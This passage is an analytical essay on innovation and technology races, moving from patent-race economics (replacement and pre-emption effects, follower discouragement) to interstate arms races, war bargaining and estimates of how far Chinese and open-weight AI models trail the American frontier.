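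Suppose instead that many firms make the product at a cost of 8. Competition keeps the price at 8, and nobody makes a profit. A firm that patents the new process can sell four units at just under 8 and earn almost 8 a year. The invention is worth more to this firm than to the monopolist, because the monopolist gives up an old profit of 4 to get the new one. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect.

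In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) points out that the argument is less certain for new products than for cheaper processes. A monopolist that sells both the old and new versions of a product can offer them to different customers and earn more than a newcomer that sells only the new one.

Arrow's monopolist faces no threat of entry. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered an incumbent that will face a competitor if someone else gets the patent. If a newcomer patents the process that lowers the cost to 6, the two firms share the market. By the formula used earlier for two competing firms, the newcomer earns 7.1 a year and the incumbent 0.4. The incumbent would therefore pay up to 8.6 a year for the patent, more than the 7.1 it is worth to the newcomer. This difference, called the pre-emption effect, arises because two competing firms together earn less than a monopolist,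 so the incumbent loses more from entry than the newcomer gains.

The incumbent loses this advantage if the invention is so good that the old process can't compete with it. Suppose the new process lowers the cost to 2. Its owner then makes the most profit by charging 7, which is less than the old cost of making the product.

| Yearly value of winning the patent | New cost of 6 | New cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
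| To a monopolist with no possible rival | 5 | 21 |
| To an incumbent that a newcomer threatens | 8.6 | 25 |
| To the newcomer | 7.1 | 25 |

An incumbent may patent a process and leave it unused, as Vickers (1985) notes in *Patent Races and Market Structure*. This resembles keeping a weapon hidden and unused, except that the patent also stops the rival from using the same invention.

Pre-emption soon becomes too expensive if there are several ways into the market. Suppose a newcomer needs a patent to enter and would produce at a cost of 8, the same as the incumbent's. Entry would cut the incumbent's profit from 4 to 1.8, a loss of 2.2, and the newcomer would earn 1.8. The incumbent can therefore afford to outbid the newcomer for one such patent. If there are two, it would have to pay 3.6 in total to avoid the same loss. A technology near its ceiling may leave fewer ways into the market, which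 would make pre-emption cheaper.

Gilbert and Newbery treat research as an auction that the highest bidder is sure to win. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, assumes instead that nobody knows who will invent first, and finds that the incumbent invests less than the challenger. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. According to Vickers, her result holds for inventions that make the old technology obsolete or nearly so.

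The contest is close with the profits in the example, assuming that research costs rise with the square of a firm's effort and that both firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. If research is costly enough that the larger invention takes almost three years to arrive on average, the challenger wins 51 percent of the time. With the same research costs, the smaller invention takes about nine years, and the challenger wins 52 percent of the time. But if research costs a tenth as much, the smaller invention arrives in about a year, and the incumbent wins 52 percent of the time because its old profit matters less when it would soon end anyway.

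Vickers thinks Reinganum overstated the importance of uncertainty. Gilbert and Newbery in effect let the incumbent commit to a research budget first, whereas Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. When Gilbert and Newbery had both firms choose simultaneously, they found an example in which the challenger was more likely to win even without uncertainty about research.

### When a follower gives up

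In all these models, each firm sets its research effort once, but a real follower can watch the leader and respond. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, study two firms that can each advance by zero, one or two steps per period. Taking two steps in a period costs more than twice as much as taking one. Each firm learns about the other's progress only at the end of the period. A follower two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader then proceeds one step at a time. A follower one step behind may still try to catch up.

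Suppose the patent is worth 70, one step costs 4, and two steps in the same period cost 10. The leader needs three more steps and the follower needs four. If the follower knew the leader would take only one step, the follower would take two and draw level. Each firm would then spend 10 for an even chance of the patent. Drawing level is therefore worth 35 − 10 = 25 to the follower and costs only 10.

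The leader therefore does worse if it is predictably slow. In equilibrium, it takes two steps 60 percent of the time, just often enough that the follower expects to gain nothing by chasing. The follower gives up 94 percent of the time, and the leader's expected gain is about 56. If the leader committed to one step, the follower would certainly chase, and the leader's expected gain would be only 21.

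A serious objection to slowing down is that the follower gives up because the leader might hurry, so a leader that promises not to hurry may bring a discouraged rival back into the race. Even a two-step lead isn't safe then. Suppose the leader has four steps left and has committed to one step per period, while the follower has six steps left. The leader needs four periods, but the follower can finish in three, spending 30 to win a patent worth 70. In the original model, a leader two steps ahead can go slowly only because it remains free to speed up.

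The earlier model with a ceiling left out this response because it assumed that the follower's own research never changes. Against a follower whose own research added two points a year, the leader stayed ahead for 16.7 years by holding a 10-point gap and for 9.8 years by jumping to the ceiling. But if the jump discourages the follower so much that it stops its own research and only copies, the leader stays ahead for 17.9 years, longer than with the steady gap. And if the steady gap encourages the follower to raise its own research from two points a year to a little over four, the leader gains nothing by holding back.

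On the other hand, a follower has less reason to give up under a ceiling than in a patent race. The loser of a patent race gets nothing, but a follower that reaches the ceiling late is still the leader's equal from then on, so it may keep trying to catch up even if it can never overtake the leader.

Followers also differ in how easily they give up. In models that Vickers developed with Christopher Harris, two firms take turns to advance toward a patent, and usually one of them behaves as though the other didn't exist. Whether a firm is far enough ahead to do this depends on each firm's patience, its skill at research and how much it values the patent, and on the distance left. A follower that values the patent highly may therefore stay in a race that another firm would leave.

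Luck can also keep a follower in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues consider two-stage research, in which the firm that is behind may finish the first stage before its rival and become more likely to win. If the follower can't jump ahead this way and the leader sees its progress immediately, even a tiny lead can make the follower drop out. The sooner a leader can detect that a rival is catching up, the smaller the lead it needs to slow its research safely.

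### Races that end and ladders that don't

Vickers finds that in a race with a last step and uncertain progress, firms compete hardest when they are close together and have few stages left. A leader with a rival just behind it should therefore speed up near the end. The last step in this race is the point where the competition ends, which is different from a limit on how far the technology can improve.

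Other economists describe competition as a quality ladder with no top rung, on which firms keep inventing better versions of a product. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews (2016) assumes that each extra step of lead adds less to the leader's profit than the step before. A leader might earn 4 a year when one step ahead, 6 when two ahead and 7 when three ahead, so the third step adds half as much as the second.

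Both firms in this model try hardest when the gap is small. A follower that falls further behind faces higher research costs and becomes discouraged. A leader that moves further ahead has less to gain from another step and less reason to fear its rival.

In Andrews's model, a follower can overtake the leader with one success, but in the 2001 model by Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers, it has to catch up step by step. Firms also advance step by step in Johannes Hörner's 2004 model, but they don't necessarily try hardest when they are close. Andrews explains that a leader with a moderate lead has no urgent need to defend it or to discourage its rival, so it isn't clear how hard the leader should work.

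Technology has no ceiling in Andrews's model, so the leader's effort depends only on the gap between the firms, not on how advanced they already are. A leader may ease off because a larger lead is worth little more, which was also a condition for it to gain from slowing down under a ceiling. But it has no reason to save inventions for later, because there will always be more to make.

A large gap doesn't always discourage a follower. Andrews adds an unconventional research method that is less likely to work but costs the same no matter how far behind a firm is. His example is from the 1980s, when two IBM researchers in Zurich discovered a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a record high temperature. Most experts expected such a material to come from organic compounds, which neither researcher knew well. Once a follower switches to an unconventional method, the leader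 can't discourage it further by widening the gap.

Scarce opportunities may make a leader spend more on research. In Zeira's growth model, each industry has only one possible invention per period. If the invention is worth five times what a research team could earn in ordinary production, five teams pursue it, although one would be enough.

Having several ways to search reduces the waste but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose three methods have a 50, 25 and 12.5 percent chance of success, and a successful invention is worth eight times a team's ordinary earnings. Four teams then use the first method, two use the second and one uses the third. These seven teams together have an 87.5 percent chance of success, but three teams, each using a different method, would have the same chance.

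In Zeira's model, a single firm may take over the search if researchers dislike risk. It then employs more teams than would compete independently, because it has to deter other firms from searching. If there is only one way to search, the firm could dismiss most of its teams without delaying the invention, but a rival might then find the invention first and displace it as leader.

### Evidence from disk drives

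Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that computer disk drive makers behind the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's theory predicts. The pattern remained after he allowed for differences in technological opportunity, limits on financing, and firms entering or leaving the industry. It was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when there were many new entrants, perhaps because firms in those cases pay less attention to any particular rival.

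*Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023), a study of how past research affects competition, cites Khanna (1995) and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004), which also found trailing firms trying to catch up.

Lerner's result doesn't show why leaders innovated less. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2011) tried to separate the possible reasons. He studied the change from 5.25-inch drives, which desktop computers used in the 1980s, to the 3.5-inch drives that became popular in the 1990s. His data came from annual industry reports covering 1981 to 1998.

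Igami first estimated how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes of drive and how much the drives cost to make. From these estimates, he calculated the profit firms could expect with different numbers of competitors. He then used the timing of each firm's move to the smaller drive to estimate what introducing it cost incumbents and newcomers. Finally, he simulated the industry again with firms ignoring one incentive at a time.

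Incumbents had much lower innovation costs than newcomers and strong reasons to pre-empt them, yet they introduced the smaller drive later. The replacement effect explained at least 51 percent of their delay. This estimate depends on Igami's model, since he inferred innovation costs from firms' behaviour instead of observing them. But it suggests that much of what looks like bureaucratic slowness in large firms may be a reluctance to compete with their own products.

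Engineers throughout the industry largely knew which technologies were coming, so the delay measures how long firms waited to sell the smaller drive and is weak evidence of who could invent it. The incumbents resembled a state that keeps a new weapon out of service, except that they were protecting their income from older drives and could hardly hide an idea that the whole industry already knew. Waiting too long could also put a firm out of business. By about 2000, the firms that made only 5.25-inch drives had disappeared.

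Leaders aren't slower at every kind of innovation. Clancy explains in *Big firms have different incentives* that a large firm has an incentive to improve its production process because it can spread the cost over more units. But the replacement effect discourages it from inventing new products. In his survey, Gilbert found modest evidence that process innovations are more profitable for large firms, and little evidence that monopoly encourages new products.

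### From firms to states

A patent can settle a contest between firms because it prevents the loser from using the invention. A state that invents a weapon first has no such right over its rivals. It therefore has less reason to hurry to pre-empt them, and they have less reason to give up when they fall behind. A state may also lose its security by leaving an arms race, while a firm that drops out of a race may lose only its research spending.

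States also have no sales to lose, whereas a monopolist that introduces a better product sells less of its old one even if no rival copies it. *Dreadnought* also reduced the value of Britain's older battleships, but mainly because other navies could build such ships too. If only Britain had had dreadnoughts, its older battleships would still have been as useful against other navies' battleships as before.

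Leading firms can buy inventions they didn't make. *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets*, a study of dominant firms and technology transfer, cites Google's purchases of Android and YouTube and Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argues that if firms can sell their patents, a newcomer that is better at research will always win the patent race. The incumbent can then buy the patent and keep its monopoly. Vickers doubts that competition authorities would usually allow this. A leading state can't buy out a rival's weapons programme, though it may be able to hire the rival's scientists.

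Finally, firms can take a partner to court if it breaks an agreement. A firm that shares unpatented know-how can also threaten to license it to the partner's competitors if the partner doesn't pay. No court can make two states comply with an agreement to slow down, so the leader has to rely mainly on detecting cheating and threatening to resume its research. That threat works only if the leader can get back to full speed before the follower overtakes it.

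## When should a leader hurry instead?

A leader that slows down accepts a smaller lead now to stay ahead for longer. Anything that could take away those extra years is a reason to hurry.

### A finish line below the ceiling

If a finish line lies below the ceiling, the tie that the leader slows down to postpone never comes.

Suppose again that the leader is at 80 and the follower at 60, each gaining five points a year, and that the finish line is at 95. The leader gets there in three years, or in five if it slows to three points a year. It stays ahead at either pace, so it wins unless the follower has a breakthrough. Suppose that each year the follower has a 5 percent chance of one that takes it straight across the line. The leader's risk of losing is then 14 percent at full speed and 23 percent at the slower pace. Slowing down gives the leader at most two more years of its present lead,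 so it should hurry if winning is worth more than about 24 years of that lead.

*Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s as an example of a technology with very high stakes. Had it succeeded, it might have made Soviet nuclear weapons much less useful and put the United States in a dominant position. In the model from Koubi's earlier paper, *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998), the leader spends more than the follower on developing a weapon, and both spend more when the follower catches up. A leader that lets the gap shrink may therefore face a more expensive race later.

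Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, find a related pattern across 20 technologies and nearly 160 countries. Over the past 200 years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. This broad pattern is only indirect evidence about how one close rival would respond to a leader's slowdown.

Developing a technology first is decisive only if the winner can then keep rivals from developing it too, as a patent lets a firm do. Many races that seem to have a finish line don't meet this condition. The United States had the atomic bomb first, in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

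### When nobody knows where the line is

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states whose research produces discoveries at random times. Each new discovery by the leading state has the same chance of being the decisive one, transformative AI. If that chance is 10 percent, the leader is on average ten discoveries away from transformative AI, however many it has already made. It therefore can't go slowly at first and speed up near the end.

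A gap still protects the leader, because the follower has to draw level before it can discover anything new. Suppose that both sides race and the next discovery is equally likely to come from either. If *θ* is the chance that a new discovery is decisive and the follower is *G* discoveries behind, the follower wins with probability

½ × 1/(1 + √*θ*)^*G*.

With *θ* at 10 percent, this is 38 percent for a follower one discovery behind, 13 percent for one that is five behind, and 3 percent for one that is ten behind. Now suppose that a leader five discoveries ahead halves its research and returns to full speed only when the follower draws level. The follower's chance of winning rises from 13 to 33 percent. (This calculation simplifies Stafford and Trager's model and isn't in their paper.)

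A leader may also be able to persuade the follower not to compete. In the agreement that Stafford and Trager study, the follower stops its research while the leader keeps inventing at full speed. The leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

Whether the two sides can agree depends on the gap between them and on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If those discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind accepts the offer, or gives up without one. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. It gives the leader a reason to hurry early, because the leader can relax once the follower has lost hope.

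If ordinary discoveries are worth more, the follower would do research however far behind it was, and a large gap may prevent an agreement. In one numerical example, both sides accept an agreement only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. A follower one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more ahead has so little to fear that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in this example from 4 to 1, the follower would accept at any gap, but the leader would never share. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the two sides race whatever the gap.

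Paying the follower in cash instead of technology sometimes fails. While the follower does no research, the leader pulls further ahead, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and would start racing before the payments stopped. The leader foresees that too, so the agreement collapses from the start. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to threaten the leader, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

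Stafford and Trager compare their agreement to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The first American and Soviet draft simply barred other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Several countries thought capable of building a bomb within a decade objected, and the superpowers added promises of help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

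The comparison is imperfect. The leaders already had the weapon, so there was no race to be first. Alliances also gave many countries a reason not to build a bomb, and some studies find that civilian help makes a weapons programme more likely. In the model, the leader shares partly because a follower doing its own research may cause accidents that harm both sides, so it would have less reason to share a harmless technology.

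### Turning a short lead into lasting gains

A state may lose its technological lead but keep what it won while ahead, such as territory, allies, or an industry that supplies everyone else. In the earlier model, a leader that held a steady 10-point gap was superior for 16.7 years, and one that jumped to the ceiling was superior for 6.9 fewer years.

Suppose, though, that the much larger gap after the jump lets the leader gain something permanent, worth half as much each year as being superior. By the time the steady leader's superiority ends, this gain has been worth 8.3 years of superiority, which already exceeds the loss, and it continues forever. Patience, which usually favours slowing down, here gives the leader more reason to hurry, because a patient leader gives more weight to the distant years when it still has the gain.

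The non-proliferation treaty turned a temporary lead into a lasting one. It recognised five countries as nuclear-weapon states and barred all other members from having nuclear weapons. The five kept this status even though many others later became able to build a bomb. But they had to make concessions in return, including a commitment to disarm eventually, though the treaty sets no date. Four other countries now also have nuclear weapons, without being recognised as nuclear-weapon states.

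A leader needs to hurry for such gains only if a modest lead wouldn't secure them. If a 10-point gap would also have secured the new territory or industry, the leader could have had both the gain and the longer period of superiority.

### Fighting before the lead is gone

A leader can use a temporary lead to start a war. War is destructive, so two states should usually both do better by agreeing on a division that reflects their strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that one reason rational states sometimes fight anyway is that a state can't bind itself to keep an agreement once it becomes stronger. A declining state may therefore attack now, even though its rival would promise to be generous later.

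Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 a year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, owning it forever is worth 1,000. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a war today, but will have only a 50 percent chance once the follower has caught up. War costs each side 100, and the winner keeps the territory for good. War today is therefore worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 100 = 700 to the leader.

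After catching up, the follower could get 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 by fighting, which is worth 40 a year. It will never accept less, so the leader can then keep at most 60 a year. The follower's best credible offer is therefore the whole territory until it catches up and 60 percent afterwards. The value of that offer to the leader depends on how long catching up takes.

| Years until the follower has caught up | Value of the best peaceful deal to the leader | Value of war today |
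|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 700 |
| 2 | 676 | 700 |
| 3 | 708 | 700 |

The leader attacks if the shift takes one or two years, and can accept a deal if it takes three. The total loss of power is the same in each case. A mutual slowdown that cut the pace of change to a third would stretch the one-year shift to three years, and so could prevent the war.

A leader that rushes to the ceiling speeds up its own decline. In the earlier model, its lead starts shrinking by eight points a year, compared with at most three for a leader that holds a 10-point gap. The danger of war is smaller if war is more destructive. If each side would lose 150 instead of 100, the leader prefers a deal even when the shift takes only a year.

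The follower may also attack if the leader is about to cross a finish line, because it expects to lose nearly all its bargaining power at once. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to this case and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war when one country approaches superintelligence. Hurrying shortens the time in which the follower could attack, but it also makes the shift in power more sudden.

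Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism operates when states bargain over something that affects their future strength, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Advanced technology is another example, because a leader that hands it over to keep the peace strengthens its rival in the next negotiation.

### Not knowing the ceiling or the rival

A leader rarely knows whether it has reached a ceiling or only a plateau. In the earlier model, misjudging this did little harm because the leader could keep its 10-point gap forever. The mistake matters much more if the follower might get past a plateau first.

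Suppose that if the ceiling is real, slowing down gives the leader the 6.9 extra years of superiority from the earlier example. If the technology can go further, the follower may make the next breakthrough, and slowing down costs the leader 20 years of superiority on average. If *q* is the probability that the technology can go further, slowing down pays only as long as

6.9 × (1 − *q*) > 20 × *q*,

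which means that *q* must be below about 26 percent. A leader that is 70 percent sure of the ceiling should hurry, although it is probably right that little remains to be invented. The break-even probability depends heavily on the size of the possible loss.

| Years of superiority lost by slowing if the technology can go further | Probability of further progress above which slowing doesn't pay |
|---|---|
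| 5 | 58 percent |
| 20 | 26 percent |
| 60 | 10 percent |

The leader can improve these odds by learning more before it decides. At the break-even point of 26 percent, knowing for certain whether the ceiling is real would be worth about five years of superiority. This favours withholding over inventing less, since a leader that keeps doing research is more likely to notice that a plateau is ending. A leader that can quickly return to full speed also risks less by slowing down.

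A leader can hurry needlessly when it doesn't know how far behind its rival is. In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about his factories' output. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States kept building anyway, and had over a thousand by 1965. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use this case to argue that a bluff meant to discourage a rival can make the rival race harder.

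Albert Einstein said after World War II that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Americans couldn't have been confident of that at the time, and falling behind Germany would have been disastrous. A leader may be right to hurry, given the evidence it has, even if it later learns that it didn't need to.

### Do small gaps make a race more dangerous?

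A leader that slows down alone usually lets the follower get closer. If the technology is dangerous as well as useful, the smaller gap may affect how careful both sides are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a follower's catching up can make a disaster more or less likely.

In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology that would give the first successful user a decisive advantage. At any time, either can deploy it or wait to understand it better. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe.

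A simplified example shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose it expects to lose if it waits. If it deploys its crude technology now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 69 percent chance of losing. If a disaster counts as −1, losing as −0.5, and winning as 0, then waiting is worth −0.5 and deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.69 × 0.5, or about −0.46, so the follower gambles. If the two states are less hostile and losing counts as only −0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 and deploying about −0.32, so the follower waits.

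Once such a hostile follower catches up, it may be able to deploy an equally capable version far more safely, and it no longer needs to gamble to have a chance of winning, so catching up reduces the danger. But if the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower's technology is too poor to win with, the follower stays out until it has caught up, so catching up increases the danger.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that when a hostile follower is close enough to gamble, the world might be safer if the follower either caught up or fell so far behind that it gave up. A leader could then have a reason to hurry even if it cared only about safety, provided it could quickly widen its lead past the dangerous middle range. They caution against applying this too generally and think reducing hostility may work better. Their model also treats the speed of research as fixed, so it can't show whether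 the follower would work harder in response to a faster leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues examine how much a small advantage matters. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Each state's performance is its research capability minus what it sacrifices for safety. If *k* is one state's performance and *j* its rival's, the first state wins with probability

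*e*^(*mk*)/(*e*^(*mk*) + *e*^(*mj*)),

where *m* measures decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, but a 98 percent chance if *m* is 20.

In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to help a state win. When the race is completely decisive and each side knows the other's capability, the leader wins, but the size of its lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose that losing is worth 90 percent less to a state than winning. A leader with a capability lead of 0.9 then faces no risk of disaster, one with a lead of 0.45 faces a 50 percent risk, and one with a lead of 0.09 faces a 90 percent risk. These percentages aren't forecasts, but they show how a leader that lets a rival get close may have to become less cautious.

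This seems to contradict the finding that a hostile follower can become safer by catching up. The difference is that Stafford and colleagues let both sides wait for a safer version, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues make each side choose its safety level only once. A leader should worry more about a small gap if neither side can wait.

Two states compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut corners to win if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer on balance when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. They illustrate the dangers of a close and public race with the satellite launches of 1957 and 1958, when the United States reached orbit four months after the Soviet Union. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting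 off a race.

Such cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since nobody can observe decisiveness directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident scientists were. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on a secret programme. But the country had also entered the war in December 1941, which was enough to give it a reason to hurry.

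## Would rivals in AI catch up if progress levelled off?

In 2026, the best Chinese AI models were about four to eight months behind American ones. If American progress stopped, China would probably catch up, but it could take longer than four to eight months, because copying yields less as the gap closes. Even if its models matched American ones, China might not have enough chips to use them as widely.

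### Is AI near a ceiling?

AI progress can seem to level off because a test has become too easy. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research institute Epoch AI, scores on a furniture assembly test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Once the leader and follower both score close to 100 percent, the test can't show who is ahead.

A training method can also stop producing large gains. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. GPT-4 set a record of 126.2 in March 2023. Progress then plateaued, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus beat that record by only 0.3 points. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the record has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared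 with six for models of the older kind.

A shortage of chips or electricity would stop each developer at a different level. This might preserve the gap, because a country with more computing power could go further before it ran short. Only a limit on what intelligence can achieve would be a ceiling for everyone. The index can't show whether such a ceiling exists, because it has no maximum score and covers only the tasks that researchers have thought to test.

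AI progress shows little sign of levelling off so far. No model beat the June 2026 record of 162.5 before early August, but the website Globaia, which charts the same index, has since put the record at 174. That is above the trend, though scores shift slightly between editions of the index. According to Epoch AI, the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI calls extending such a trend a naive forecast. A forecast made this way in early 2024 would have missed the jump that reasoning models brought.

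### How far behind are the followers?

Many estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which only their developers control. In May 2026, Epoch AI put this lag at four months. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The average gap in scores was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace. The four-month estimate is lower because the test is lenient. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model beats it in more than 95 percent of resampled results. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months.

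The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. The leading closed developers also don't release some of their best models. In October 2025, Epoch AI had used the same index to estimate a lag of three months and a gap of seven points.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got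 only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them.

GLM-5.2's results don't show whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps that AISI saw in two American models in April 2026, but later tests suggest they may struggle to. In a joint British and American evaluation, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reported. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber skills.

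The gap between the United States and China differs from the gap between closed and open models, because OpenAI has released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed. The table pairs each of several Chinese models that set a national record on Epoch AI's scores with the first American model that scored at least as high.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to score as high | Lag in months |
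|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 |
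| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 |

The lags show no steady trend, and each figure is rough. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone means its lag could be anywhere from three to seven months. The lags are also measured on the day a follower releases its model, when its lag is smallest.

### Why the lag is not the catch-up time

A lag measured in months can be misleading when the frontier stands still, as it did in 2023 and early 2024. In September 2023, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data was 14 points behind GPT-4. The gap fell to nine points by November, and by May 2024 DeepSeek-V2 was three points behind the best American model. But it was 14 months behind, because GPT-4 had passed its score in March 2023. Kimi K3 trailed by more points, 5.2, but by only four months.

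A Chinese model passed GPT-4's score in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4 came out. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning models a week earlier, so the gap was back to almost eight points. China also progressed faster during the plateau than a follower usually can, because several of its developers had only just begun to train large models.

Open-weight models took about as long to catch up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a separate set of tests, finds that no open-weight model matched GPT-4 for more than a year. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after the first reasoning model but didn't fully catch up with it.

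The time a follower would need to catch up after a halt depends on where its progress comes from. Published methods remain useful until the follower has adopted them all. Engineers who change employers bring know-how that nobody has written down. A follower that stole the leading model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would catch up at once. It might not know how to improve the model, but that would hardly matter near a ceiling, where little improvement is left to make.

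A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. This works only while the leader lets outsiders use the better model. It may also give a follower good scores on familiar tasks without the skill to do the hardest ones. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks.

Suppose China is 5.2 points behind and advances 14 points a year, as fast as the frontier. If all of this progress came from its own research, it would catch up about four months after a halt. The catch-up formula used earlier implies that it would take longer the more it relied on copying. The table also shows what would happen if a chip shortage halved China's own research, or if the leader had an unreleased model five points better than its best public one and China couldn't copy it.

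| Share of China's present progress that comes from copying | Months to catch up after a halt | With its own research halved | With a hidden model five points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Half | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Four-fifths | 9 | 12 | 30 |

A hidden model causes the longest delay for a follower that relies mainly on copying, because that follower has to cover the last five points with its own slow research. All these catch-up times would be longer if the last steps before a ceiling were harder than the earlier ones.

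The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. China might have caught up without the restrictions, so its short lag doesn't show that they have failed. They may also slow China more after a halt than before one. If four-fifths of China's progress comes from copying, halving its own research slows it by only a tenth while the gap is 5.2 points. After a halt, the same cut lengthens the catch-up from nine months to twelve.

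### How quickly does a fixed capability get cheaper?

Once a leader reaches the ceiling, it stops improving, but better software keeps lowering the computing power that a follower needs to catch up. Eth and Davidson estimate that software progress doubles the effect of a given amount of computing power every six months. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could train an equally good model after about 20 months.

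Comparisons of individual models suggest much faster change. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, took about an eleventh of the computing power to train and scored only two points lower. If that were the general rate, the computing power needed to reach a given score would fall more than 150-fold in a year. But the computing figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi's developers could learn from what others had already discovered, whereas a leader has to fund the discoveries itself.

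Prices vary even more. AISI compared models on cyber tasks that both could solve reliably. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for a closed model four months older, so the price fell by a factor of 2.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for a closed model five months older, so the price fell by a factor of 45.

These numbers disagree partly because they measure different things. Training a model and running it are separate costs, and a price also includes the seller's profit margin. A comparison of two models also reflects differences in size and business strategy that an average over many models would smooth out. Epoch AI compares the trend in scores with the computing power that developers used to estimate how much of the improvement came from software and how much from computing power.

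If AI progress levelled off because researchers had run out of ideas, more efficient software would help a follower less, since the same shortage would probably slow efficiency gains too.

### Could the leader pull away instead?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asks when an early lead in AI would grow by itself. Sytsma models two competing blocs, assuming that AI can replace human labour completely, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

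On its own, each gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests, but each gap also helps sustain the others. Better AI encourages wider deployment, and wider deployment produces experience that improves the AI. Both raise the leader's income, some of which buys more hardware. The leader's hardware limits how much AI it can deploy.

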